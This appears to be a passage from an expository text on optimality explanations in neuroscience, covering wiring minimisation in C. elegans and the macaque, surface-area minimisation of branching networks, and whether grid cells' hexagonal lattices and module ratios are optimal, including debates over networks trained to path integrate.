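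$$x_i = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij}x_j + \sum_k B_{ik}f_k}{\sum_j A_{ij} + \sum_k B_{ik}},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $B_{ik}$ is the strength of neuron $i$'s connection to a sense organ or muscle at the fixed position $f_k$. Each neuron should therefore sit at the weighted average position of everything it connects to. With a connection of strength 2 to a sense organ at the head (position 0) and one of strength 1 to a muscle at 0.9 of the body's length, its best position is 0.3. If cost were proportional to length instead of length squared, the best position would be 0, right beside the sense organ.

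The predictions missed the real positions by an average of 9.7 per cent of the body's length, or about a tenth of a millimetre. Predicting positions is a more demanding test than putting ganglia in order, but it is less independent of the data because, according to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Chen and her colleagues tried several cost functions, and the squared distance gave the closest match.

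The largest errors were for pioneer neurons, whose fibres grow early and guide later ones. A good position for guiding other fibres may not be the one that uses the least wire in the adult. Many motor neurons also seemed badly placed. The researchers suggested that these cells might sense the body's movements as well as drive its muscles, which would give them connections that the model had left out. In 2012 Quan Wen and colleagues found that some of the worm's motor neurons do sense bending. The departure from the optimum had led researchers to propose a function that others could test without measuring wire.

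Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, studied 277 of the worm's neurons and 95 areas of macaque cortex. They kept all the connections and used simulated annealing to search for layouts with less wiring, rearranging three components at a time. To avoid settling too soon on a mediocre layout, the algorithm accepts some changes that lengthen the wiring, but fewer as the search goes on. The best layouts they found used 48 per cent less wire for the worm and 32 per cent less for the macaque.

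When Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged the macaque's cortical areas at random, every layout needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real one. A directed search, however, found layouts that needed less wire than the real one. Even swapping just two areas shortened the wiring in 29 per cent of cases.

Some of these swaps could not happen in a real brain. The primary visual cortex covers about 1,200 square millimetres and another area covers about 50, so swapping them would push other areas out of place. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas that differed in size by 5 per cent or less, the saving fell to 12.5 per cent. In the worm, they measured straight lines between cell bodies, although synapses can lie elsewhere along the fibres. Moving the neurons' positions at random, typically by about a tenth of the body's length, made little difference to the saving. But their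 algorithm could put neurons only in the 277 places that neurons already occupy, and allowing other positions might save much more wiring.

The worm studies do not contradict one another, because they address different features and compare them with different sets of alternatives. The ganglia can be in the best possible order even if the neurons inside them are poorly placed. Kaiser and Hilgetag found something similar in the macaque, where they confirmed an earlier report that 11 prefrontal areas have the best placement, although the cortex as a whole does not. Saving wire may therefore explain a coarse feature of a nervous system without explaining a finer one.

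### Adding a second objective

Brains could use less wire if they had fewer long connections, but Kaiser and Hilgetag proposed that these connections reduce the number of steps a signal takes between components. They built networks that kept the components' real positions and the number of connections, but used the shortest connections available. These networks needed up to 90 per cent less wire, but signals had to take more steps. Extra steps add delay and noise, and give a signal more chances to fail at a synapse.

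A small example shows how this second objective changes what is optimal. Suppose four components lie in a row and we link them with three connections. We can join them in a chain or connect one component, the hub, directly to the other three. The last column gives the average number of steps between two components, taken over all six pairs.

| Network | Total wire | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 1.67 |
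| Hub in the second place | 4 | 1.50 |
| Hub at the end of the row | 6 | 1.50 |

The chain uses the least wire, and the hub networks need the fewest steps. To choose between them, we must decide how much extra wire we would accept to save a step. If the objective is to minimise wire plus $w$ times the average number of steps, the chain is best when $w$ is below 6 and the network with its hub in the second place is best when $w$ is above 6. Someone who chose $w$ after seeing the animal could call either network optimal. But the network with its hub at the end of the row is not optimal for any value of $w$, because moving the hub to the second place saves wire and adds no steps.

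Real nervous systems have the same problem as the hub at the end of the row. Swapping the positions of two areas does not change which areas connect to each other, so it does not change the number of steps between areas. Rearranging the macaque cortex this way could save 32 per cent of its wire, or 12.5 per cent if only areas of similar size were swapped, without adding steps to its processing paths. Short paths may explain why the cortex has long connections, but they cannot explain why its areas are not better placed for the connections they have. Explaining that would require another factor, such as limits on how a brain can grow.

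The evidence that brains minimise steps is also weaker than it first appears. On a scale from 0 (the shortest possible paths) to 1 (the longest), the real networks scored close to 0, but so did networks whose components Kaiser and Hilgetag connected at random, which scored between 0.011 and 0.021. Almost any network with a good number of long connections has short paths, whether or not anything favoured short paths.

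Even so, there is good reason to consider more than one objective. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* turned to communication efficiency after finding that neither wiring cost nor the neurons' cell lineage could determine the worm's pattern of connections. A theory with two objectives can also make predictions. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* (Szekely, Sheftel and colleagues, 2013) studied systems that must repair damage without making too many repair proteins. The best compromises lie on a curve, so measuring a few of a system's properties is enough to infer the rest. A system that lies off the curve is not an optimal compromise, whatever the relative importance of the two objectives.

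Adding an objective is a rescue if its only support is that the first objective failed. The proposal about motor neurons was not a rescue, because physiologists could check whether the cells sense movement. *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans* tested the idea that some of the worm's connections are optimally wired even though the whole network is not. This could be a discovery about which connections matter most, but a large network contains a great many subnetworks, so the idea needs a reason for choosing one other than how well it fits.

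### Surface area instead of length

In 1986 the worm became the first animal with a published map of all its neural connections. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (Kulkarni and Bassett, 2024) lists neuron-level maps of an adult fruit fly's brain, a larval zebrafish, and parts of mouse and human cortex. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and the number of ways to arrange them has some 660,000 digits, so nobody can rank the real layout among all the alternatives as Cherniak did for the ganglia. But the newer maps trace the course of each fibre, which Kaiser and Hilgetag had to approximate with a straight line, so researchers can examine the shape of the wiring.

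*Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) analyses neurons from human cortex and the fruit fly's central brain, along with blood vessels, trees, corals and a small plant. The work comes from the group of Albert-László Barabási, a physicist who studies networks. The paper concerns how fibres branch rather than where neurons sit. The shortest network that joins a set of points, called a Steiner graph, often has extra branch points between them. At each one, a branch splits into exactly two, and all three branches lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other.

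Real branches often depart from these rules. In the human neurons, 17 per cent of branch points split into three, compared with 6.5 per cent in the fly neurons. The branches at a split tended not to lie in a single plane, and the distribution of angles did not peak at 120 degrees in any of the six kinds of network.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the networks minimise surface area instead. They treated each branch as a tube with a minimum circumference and required the tubes to join smoothly. Searching directly for the smallest surface is impractical, but string theorists had already worked on an equivalent problem. They describe particle interactions as branching surfaces with the least possible area, according to Physics Today's *The new math of network optimization courtesy of string theory*.

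For very thin tubes, the smallest surface follows the Steiner graph. As the tubes get thicker, two neighbouring branch points move together until they merge into one that splits three ways. The theory predicts that a side branch will leave at a right angle if its circumference is less than about 0.6 of the main branch's. An older theory, which minimised the volume of simple cylinders, predicted right angles only as the side branch's thickness approached zero. Among branch points where the main branch kept about the same thickness, 18.4 per cent in human neurons and 13.8 per cent in fly neurons had right-angled sprouts. More than 90 per cent of the human sprouts ended at a synapse.

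Ginestra Bianconi, a network scientist who did not take part in the study, told Physics World that it shows brains and blood vessels minimise surface area rather than length. The evidence supports this for the local shape of branches. Minimising surface area explains several violations of the Steiner rules together and predicts right-angled sprouts over a range of thicknesses, so it is more than an ad hoc repair of the old hypothesis. But the thickness at which right angles changed to other angles varied from 0.52 of the main branch's thickness in the fly's neurons to 0.92 in corals. The networks were also 25 per cent longer on average than their Steiner graphs, and Meng and colleagues think that function may matter more at larger scales. The study also does not test whether neurons or cortical areas are in the best places.

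The similarity between neurons, trees and corals also suggests that the result comes from how branched tubes grow in general, not from the particular needs of nervous systems.

### Other causes of a good layout

In 1979 the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. They argued that its followers divide an organism into separate traits and assume that natural selection has made each as good as it can be. If one adaptive explanation fails, adaptationists look for another. If a trait is clearly not the best, they call it a compromise between competing demands. They seldom consider that the trait might have no adaptive explanation. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any builder who sets a dome on arches will produce these spaces, though the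 mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces could seem to exist for the sake of the mosaics.

In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) applies a similar criticism to efficient coding. If no known objective fits a neural feature, a researcher can always say that the right one has not been found yet, so no observation can refute the general claim that the nervous system is optimal. Kim accepts that explanations based on an organism's history are equally hard to refute, and recommends them mainly for features that look inefficient.

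One such explanation is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. Suppose one version of a gene gives its carriers a small advantage $s$, and mutations towards it are $m$ times as common as mutations away from it. In the formula that Kim uses, the long-run odds in favour of the better version are

$$m\,e^{2N_e s}.$$

Here $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as fast as the real one. If $m = 1$ and the advantage is one in a million, an $N_e$ of 10,000, at the low end of Kim's range for vertebrates, gives odds of 1.02 to 1, so selection has almost no effect. An $N_e$ of a million, at the high end for invertebrates, gives odds of about 7 to 1. A mutation that saved a macaque a tiny length of wire could easily give too small an advantage for selection to favour it reliably,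 so some of the cortex's excess wire could persist.

Drift is a much poorer explanation of efficiency. Kim attributes most of the efficient codes to selection and argues that drift matters more for features that affect an animal's survival less directly. In one of his examples, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit that controls a lobster's digestion. About a fifth produced a similar rhythm from different combinations of cell properties, so selection for the rhythm would leave those properties free to drift.

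A good layout could also arise without selection for short wiring. Neurons may form connections with whatever happens to be close, in which case the layout explains the connections rather than the reverse. Fibres might also pull cell bodies towards each other as they grow. The squared-distance function that Chen and her colleagues minimised has the same form as the energy of stretched springs, so neurons tethered by elastic fibres would tend to settle near the predicted positions. Cherniak and colleagues report that an algorithm based on such forces can solve the worm's placement problem. The optimum would then correctly predict where neurons sit, but selection for short wiring would not be the reason they sit there. Some philosophers hold that a history of selection makes an optimality explanation causal, but in this case the cause would be tension in the fibres.

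### Measuring how optimal a system is

In 2021 Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues proposed a statistical method that estimates how optimal a system is, instead of asking whether it is optimal. It gives each possible system a probability that rises with its score on the objective. For wiring, where a shorter length $L$ is better, this becomes

$$p(\text{layout}) = \frac{e^{-\beta L}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the system tends towards the optimum. If $\beta = 0$, every layout is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the shortest layout. In the example of four components between a sense organ and a muscle, ABCD has a probability of 4 per cent when $\beta = 0$, 41 per cent when $\beta = 1$ and 87 per cent when $\beta = 3$.

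Researchers can then estimate $\beta$ by finding the value that makes the real system most probable. If an animal has the order ACBD, which has the second shortest wiring, the best estimate is about 0.9. That value gives ACBD a probability of 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if length made no difference. The evidence therefore favours a tendency towards short wiring by less than four to one, even though only one of the 24 orders has shorter wiring. For the worm's 11 ganglia, the same ratio can reach 40 million to one.

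The method can also help when data are scarce. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* notes that researchers can use optimality principles as *priors*, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which answers are likely. But a high $\beta$ shows only that the system scores well on the chosen objective compared with the stated alternatives.

*Structure of deviations from optimality in biological systems* (2009) uses a similar idea to predict which parts of a system should be furthest from the optimum. It argues that if better states are more probable, the largest deviations should occur where they do least harm. With the squared-distance cost, moving a neuron a distance $d$ from its best position adds $Kd^2$ to the total, where $K$ is the combined strength of its connections. If probability falls exponentially with cost, as in Młynarski's formula, the typical deviation is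 proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. A neuron with four times the connection strength should therefore typically be half as far from its best position. The paper reports that its rule explains the deviations of neurons in *C. elegans*. This supports the wiring hypothesis more strongly than the average error does, because the hypothesis now also accounts for how the errors vary between neurons.

The distance from the optimum also depends on whether it is measured in position or in wiring cost. Moving the neuron in the example from its best position, 0.3, to 0.4 shifts it by a tenth of the body's length, roughly the average error in the worm, but raises its wiring cost by only 6 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.57. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, show that this is common in biological systems. Many combinations of parameters near an optimum perform almost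 equally well, so a system can vary widely with little loss of performance. A neuron in the wrong place is therefore weak evidence against optimisation unless its position raises the wiring cost substantially. The macaque's possible saving of 32 per cent is stronger evidence, because it is a difference in cost.

Processes other than selection could also produce this pattern. Physicists use the same exponential formula for objects on springs that heat jostles at random, where a strongly tethered object strays less than a weakly tethered one. Tension in a neuron's fibres might similarly pull its cell body into place. Biologists could test this by cutting the fibres while the worm is developing. If tension positions the cell body, it should then settle somewhere else.

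## Grid cells and the hexagonal map of space

Grid cells are neurons that fire in a hexagonal pattern as an animal crosses a floor. Theorists have derived this pattern from the problem of representing position with few cells, and other researchers have obtained it by training artificial networks to keep track of position. It is not always clear whether these results follow from the stated problem or from other choices the modellers made. This doubt differs from the one about the worm, whose neurons may sit close to their best positions for some reason other than short wiring.

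### Fields, lattices and modules

Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats in 2005. This area sends signals to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. A grid cell fires when the animal is near any of many points on the floor that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Each point has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers call the lattice triangular or hexagonal. The patch around a point where the cell fires is a *firing field*. By contrast, *place cells* in the hippocampus fire at a single spot or at several irregularly scattered ones.

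Grid cells form groups called *modules*. Within a module, every cell's lattice has the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are offset from one another, so together the fields cover the floor. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing increases in steps from one to the next.

Most researchers think that grid cells serve *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, removing a glutamate receptor from the part of the brain that contains grid cells disrupted mice's grid cells but not their other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

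Modules suit this task well. When the animal takes a step north, activity passes to the cell whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever field the animal was in. If each cell's fields were scattered randomly, the active cell would not determine which cell should fire next. But the firing patterns of all the cells in a module repeat together, so the brain needs other modules to distinguish between positions one lattice spacing apart.

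### The ratio between modules

Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, start from a simple example. An animal on an 8-metre track needs to know its position to within a metre. Eight place cells could do this, one for each metre. Six cells could also do it if two signalled the left or right half of the track, two more divided each half into 2-metre sections, and another two divided those into single metres. The difference grows quickly with the length of the track. A track of 1,024 metres would need 1,024 place cells but only 20 cells under the second scheme.

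Halving the scale at each step is only one option. Larger steps need fewer modules but more cells in each. To find the best compromise on a two-dimensional floor, let module $i$ have lattice spacing $\lambda_i$ and fields of diameter $l_i$. The simplest version of the theory assumes a *winner-take-all* decoder, which uses only the most active cell in each module and so locates the animal to within one field. No cell in the next, finer module can have two fields inside that area, or its signal would be ambiguous, so $\lambda_{i+1} \geq l_i$.

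A module needs enough fields to cover one repeat of the lattice, so its number of cells is proportional to $(\lambda_i/l_i)^2$. To keep this number small, fields should be as large as the ambiguity condition allows, $l_i = \lambda_{i+1}$. The number of cells is then proportional to $r_i^2$, where $r_i = \lambda_i/\lambda_{i+1}$ is the ratio between neighbouring scales. The required resolution fixes the product of all the $r_i^2$, and a sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal, so all the ratios should have the same value $r$.

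If the animal has to distinguish $R$ patches of floor, $m$ modules must satisfy $r^{2m} = R$, so $m = \ln R/(2\ln r)$. The total number of cells is proportional to $m$ times $r^2$:

$$N \propto \frac{r^2}{\ln r}, \qquad \frac{dN}{dr} \propto \frac{r\,(2\ln r - 1)}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The derivative is zero when $\ln r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the best ratio is $r = \sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$. The resolution $R$ affects the number of modules but not the ratio. The table uses $R = 10{,}000$, roughly what a rat needs to locate itself to within 10 centimetres in an area 10 metres across.

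| Ratio $r$ | Modules | Relative cells per module ($r^2$) | Total cells above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 25.3 | 1.44 | 45% |
| 1.42 | 13.1 | 2.02 | 6% |
| 1.65 | 9.2 | 2.72 | 0% |
| 2.00 | 6.6 | 4.00 | 6% |
| 3.00 | 4.2 | 9.00 | 51% |

In 2012 Hanne Stensola and colleagues recorded up to four or five modules in single rats. Wei and colleagues reanalysed the data and found an average ratio of 1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over 24 pairs of modules. A smaller set of recordings, which Caswell Barry and colleagues published in 2007, gives 1.64 ± 0.09 over six pairs.

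Only the second figure is almost exactly $\sqrt{e}$. But Wei and colleagues also worked out the best ratio for a decoder that combines the noisy responses of all the cells statistically, and it is about 1.44. This ratio is lower because neighbouring peaks add some ambiguity even when they lie outside the most likely area, which favours smaller steps. Each set of recordings therefore matches the best ratio for a different decoder. Since nobody knows which decoder the brain uses, the theory predicts only a range of about 1.4 to 1.7.

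That is a weaker result than the match with $\sqrt{e}$ suggests, and the flat minimum weakens it further. With the winner-take-all decoder, any ratio between 1.43 and 1.96 needs at most 5 per cent more cells than the best one. With the statistical decoder, the range is 1.28 to 1.66. The result is also weaker because the measured ratio was already known, although no one adjusted a parameter to fit it. *The Sense of Place* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2013), which presented an earlier version of the theory, had already compared its results with Stensola's measurements.

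The ratio may not be constant. Ratios for individual pairs of modules range from 1.2 to 2.0, and recording many modules in one animal is difficult. Dorrell and Whittington doubt that a single ratio fits the data well, and point to a model of brain development that predicts unequal ratios and also seems to match.

The derivation also relies on a constraint that other theorists reject. Wei and colleagues require each module to resolve the ambiguity in the next, with the largest spacing about as wide as the area the animal has to represent. Without this constraint, the modules could together represent a much larger area. On a track, a module that repeats every 3 metres and one that repeats every 4 metres return to the same combination only after 12 metres. An animal that used its modules this way would have no particular reason to prefer $\sqrt{e}$. Wei and colleagues defend their constraint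 with anatomy. Each part of the hippocampus receives input from only a limited stretch of the entorhinal cortex, so it may have to resolve position without input from all the modules. This is independent evidence for the constraint, although it doesn't rule out the alternative.

The circuit itself could also produce a constant ratio. In *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018), Louis Kang and Balasubramanian modelled layers of grid cells in which inhibition becomes broader from one end of the region to the other, so the spacing tends to grow. Excitation between the layers resists this growth except where two triangular lattices fit together. The spacing therefore jumps by fixed ratios, within the observed range, although nothing in the model minimises the number of cells. Evolution might have favoured such a circuit because it uses few cells,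 but the measured ratio alone cannot show that it did.

### Packing circles

The argument for a hexagonal lattice is stronger because it depends less on the decoder. Suppose neighbouring fields must be at least a distance $\lambda$ apart to avoid ambiguity. With that spacing, the repeating unit of a square lattice has area $\lambda^2$, and that of a hexagonal lattice has area $(\sqrt{3}/2)\lambda^2$, or about $0.87\lambda^2$. The cells in a module need to cover one repeating unit, so a hexagonal lattice needs 87 cells where a square lattice needs 100.

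The best lattice has the smallest repeat for a given distance between neighbours. Finding it is equivalent to packing equal circles as densely as possible, since circles of diameter $\lambda$ centred on the lattice points touch but do not overlap. Such circles fill $\pi/\sqrt{12}$ of the plane on a triangular lattice, about 91 per cent, and $\pi/4$ on a square lattice, about 79 per cent. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that no lattice packs circles more densely than the triangular one. Axel Thue later extended the result to irregular arrangements, but Lagrange's theorem is enough here because the strategy set contains only lattices.

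Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2014), in *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, reached the same theorem from a different objective. They asked which lattice gives a module the most *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an ideal decoder could work out the animal's position from the cells' responses. This information is inversely proportional to the area of the lattice's repeating unit, so the densest packing is again the best. The triangular lattice gives about 15.5 per cent more Fisher information than the square one.

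As with the simple cells of visual cortex, two objectives lead to the same result, so we can't infer from the result which objective is right. The agreement still reassures theorists who want to explain the hexagons, because the result doesn't depend on exactly how the brain reads the code.

The packing argument treats each firing field as a circle. Kerscher (2026), in *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry*, tested this assumption with recordings from a rat that foraged for about 140 minutes in a square arena. After correcting for the stretching of each cell's lattice, Kerscher measured how firing varied with direction around the centre of one field in each of 140 cells from one module. The fields showed no more sixfold variation than simulated circular fields, and much less than simulated fields with a slight hexagonal shape. The assumption therefore held, at least in this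 module of one rat. A standard model of the grid circuit also produced round fields, so the finding doesn't favour an optimality explanation over a purely mechanistic one.

The circuit offers a serious rival explanation here as well. In the leading mechanistic models, continuous attractor networks, cells excite or inhibit each other according to how far apart their preferred positions are. Bumps of activity form and push each other away until they settle into a hexagonal arrangement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such networks readily produce triangular lattices and suggest that the result also happens to save neurons. Separating the two explanations requires a case where saving neurons would lead to a different pattern from the one the circuit produces.

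### Adding a dimension

Researchers can test how grid cells depend on the number of dimensions by studying animals that climb or fly, whereas they cannot add a dimension to space-time to test its effect on planetary orbits. If the brain uses the most efficient grid for the space an animal moves through, the firing fields in three dimensions should be spheres packed as densely as possible. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that the densest lattice is the one greengrocers use to stack oranges, in which each sphere has twelve neighbours at the same distance. Hales, who also proved the honeycomb theorem, showed that no irregular arrangement is denser, though a different stacking of the same layers is equally dense. For the winner-take-all decoder, the best ratio between the scales of successive modules should also fall, from $\sqrt{e}$ to the cube root of $e$, about 1.40. Both groups of theorists published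 the packing prediction several years before anyone could test it.

In 2021 two teams reported that grid cells did not form the predicted regular lattice in three-dimensional space. Gily Ginosar and colleagues recorded from bats in flight. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, neighbouring fields tended to be a similar distance apart, but the angles between them varied, so the order was only local and no lattice extended through the room. Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues (2021), in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats*, let rats forage in a cubic climbing frame. The cells fired with normal timing and their fields stayed in the same places, but the fields were larger, sparser and more variable in size than on a flat floor. The fields were also arranged irregularly, and unlike in the bats, the distances between them were consistent with chance.

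The theorem about spheres is still true, so one of the other assumptions must be wrong for these animals. In the published version of their paper, Mathis, Stemmler and Herz identify a candidate, the assumption that an animal needs equal resolution everywhere and in every direction. They note that a surface-dwelling animal might not devote neurons to a full map of three-dimensional space. This could explain why the prediction fails in rats, but it is less convincing for bats, which Wei and colleagues had singled out as a good test.

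In *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*, Mirko Klukas, Marcus Lewis and Ila Fiete proposed that each module keeps its two-dimensional lattice and does not respond to movement in one direction. If this direction differs between modules, they can together locate the animal in three dimensions without a regular three-dimensional lattice. The theory predicts fields that stretch into columns, but the bats' fields seem to be compact in all three dimensions.

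Qi and Yartsev (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats*, give a different reading. They analysed flights in the laboratory and in the wild and found that each flight path lies roughly in a plane. When they mapped firing onto the plane of motion, a hexagonal lattice described it well. They also found signs that the activity of a whole module lies on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. A two-dimensional lattice produces a torus because moving far enough in either of two directions returns the module to its starting state, whereas a three-dimensional lattice would also repeat in a third direction.

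If Qi and Yartsev are right, the earlier theory used the wrong strategy set, because the circuit can only make two-dimensional maps. The packing theorem could still explain why a map on a plane is hexagonal. The evidence about flight paths comes from behaviour rather than from the cells, so this revision has some support independent of the failed prediction. Extending the account to the rats would take more work, because their fields were irregular even at the bottom of the climbing frame.

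Results in one dimension also suggest that the circuit is two-dimensional. On a narrow track, the most efficient code would have evenly spaced fields, with the spacing changing by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) from one module to the next. But Dorrell and Whittington report that grid cells on a track behave as if the track were a slice through their usual lattice. The brain seems to reuse its two-dimensional map for lines, and perhaps for flight, rather than finding the best code for each space. The optimality explanation is therefore most plausible for a circuit that evolved for surfaces, and it poorly explains what the same circuit does elsewhere.

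### Training networks to track position

Networks trained on path integration seemed to offer a more direct test. A researcher could specify the task, let training find a solution and see whether grid cells appeared. The usual network is *recurrent*, which means that its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next:

$$g(t+1) = \phi\big(W g(t) + U a(t) + b\big).$$

Here $g(t)$ is the activity of the hidden units, $a(t)$ is the animal's velocity, and $\phi$ is a fixed function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $U$ and $b$ so that the network's outputs indicate the current position, given a starting point and a series of velocities. After training, the researcher maps each hidden unit's average activity across the floor, as a physiologist would map a neuron's.

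In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to output the two coordinates of a position. Some units developed stripes and others grids, though the grids were often square. In the same year Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in part of a larger navigation system whose outputs imitated place cells. During training the team used dropout, randomly silencing half the units in the layer where the patterns appeared. Critics later argued that these patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

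Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, obtained clearer hexagons and explained them mathematically. Their outputs also imitated place cells, but each had an inhibitory surround, so its target activity was a narrow bell curve minus a wider one. A single bell curve varies smoothly and consists mostly of low spatial frequencies. Subtracting a wider curve removes the lowest ones and leaves a peak at an intermediate frequency. If the two curves have widths $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ and equal volume, the peak lies at

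$$k^{*2} = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_E^2}.$$

When the widths are 12 and 24 centimetres, the favoured wave repeats about every 78 centimetres. A network with limited capacity can best reproduce these targets by using waves of this length.

Waves of a single wavelength can combine into many patterns. According to the theory, hexagons arise because the units' activity cannot be negative. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square lattice with values from −2 to 2, while adding three waves at 60 degrees gives a triangular lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. The triangular lattice has higher peaks and shallower troughs, so the constant needed to make it nonnegative is smaller relative to its peaks. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later summarised the result in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, writing that networks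 trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells.

This summary omits the targets, but in the calculation hexagons need both nonnegative activity and a favoured wavelength. The wavelength comes from the inhibitory surround that the researchers gave the outputs.

### No free lunch

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how much depended on such choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the function $\phi$, the training algorithm and the encoding of the output. The five encodings were ordinary coordinates, a distance and an angle, plain bell curves, and two versions of bell curves with a surround. A network passed the task if its average error was under 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at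 least one unit had a high *grid score*, which reflects how well a unit's map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees.

According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units. The second figure can't readily be read as a probability, because it depends on which settings the researchers tried, and they concentrated on settings that had worked before. The comparison between encodings is more informative. Coordinates, angles and plain bell curves produced no grid cells. Only one form of bell curve with a surround produced them with any regularity. The other form produced them in one run out of 1,086, and two runs that differed from that one only in their random starting values produced none.

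The successful networks also lacked important features of the brain's grid system. Each learned a single module, and its spacing increased with the width of the target bell curves, as expected from the formula for $k^*$. The spacing therefore isn't a prediction about the brain. Real place cells often have several fields, and the fields vary in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these features, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

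Sorscher and colleagues replied within weeks in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that the new results agreed with their published unified theory, which already specified when grids should and should not appear. They also defended the robustness of the result by varying the width of the targets from 11 to 13 centimetres, and released code in which plain bell curves led to square lattices.

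In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that their main complaint was that the unified theory concerns the frequencies in the targets rather than path integration, not that the networks needed fine-tuning. The theory's proponents had themselves obtained grids from simple networks that received no velocity signal and so could not path integrate. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test of target widths, from 8 to 20 centimetres, and found that small changes could remove the grids. When they reduced the dropout, the square lattices from plain bell curves vanished, although the networks still tracked position.

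Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case on the main question. Thousands of networks path integrate without forming grids, and some form grids without path integrating, so in these models the task is neither sufficient nor necessary for the pattern. Sorscher and colleagues can fairly say that their mathematics explains much of this, but it explains why a particular target leads to hexagons. That explanation extends to the brain only if place cells resemble the targets. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) compared two of the theory's assumptions with recordings of place cells and found evidence against both.

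Part of the trouble is that path integration can be solved in many ways, as one would expect from the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks allow fewer solutions. The researchers also knew the answer in advance. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that because networks have so many parameters, replicating an existing result is less surprising than predicting a new one.

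### What path integration adds

Although the simple claim fails, Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains something else, namely why the cells in a module share one lattice. When researchers optimise a code for position alone, some objectives produce hexagonal lattices, but those within one population point in different directions, typically 30 degrees apart. The lattices line up when the code must also support path integration.

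The reason is that path integration needs the same step to have the same effect everywhere. One way to write this requirement is

$$g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x) \quad \text{for every position } x,$$

where the matrix $W$ depends on the step $\Delta x$ but not on where the animal is. A code that merely has to distinguish positions gains nothing from this regularity. It would do better if the cells' lattices differed, because then one cell could separate positions that another confuses.

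Deriving several modules requires a further assumption about what makes a code good. A linear objective keeps rewarding a network for moving two positions' activity patterns further apart, even if they are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington use a nonlinear objective that penalises two patterns a distance $D$ apart by $e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, increasing $D$ from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the penalty by 0.56, but increasing it from 3 to 4 cuts it by only 0.01. The code therefore improves most by separating positions whose patterns are still similar. When neurons are scarce and their activity cannot be negative, the best codes are as follows.

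| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with scattered fields | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. The table corrects a common reading of Wei and colleagues' result. Grid cells are more economical than place cells with one field each, but cells with scattered fields are better still unless the code also has to support path integration. Wei and colleagues compared grids with other grids, so their calculation explains the details of a grid code but not why the brain has one.

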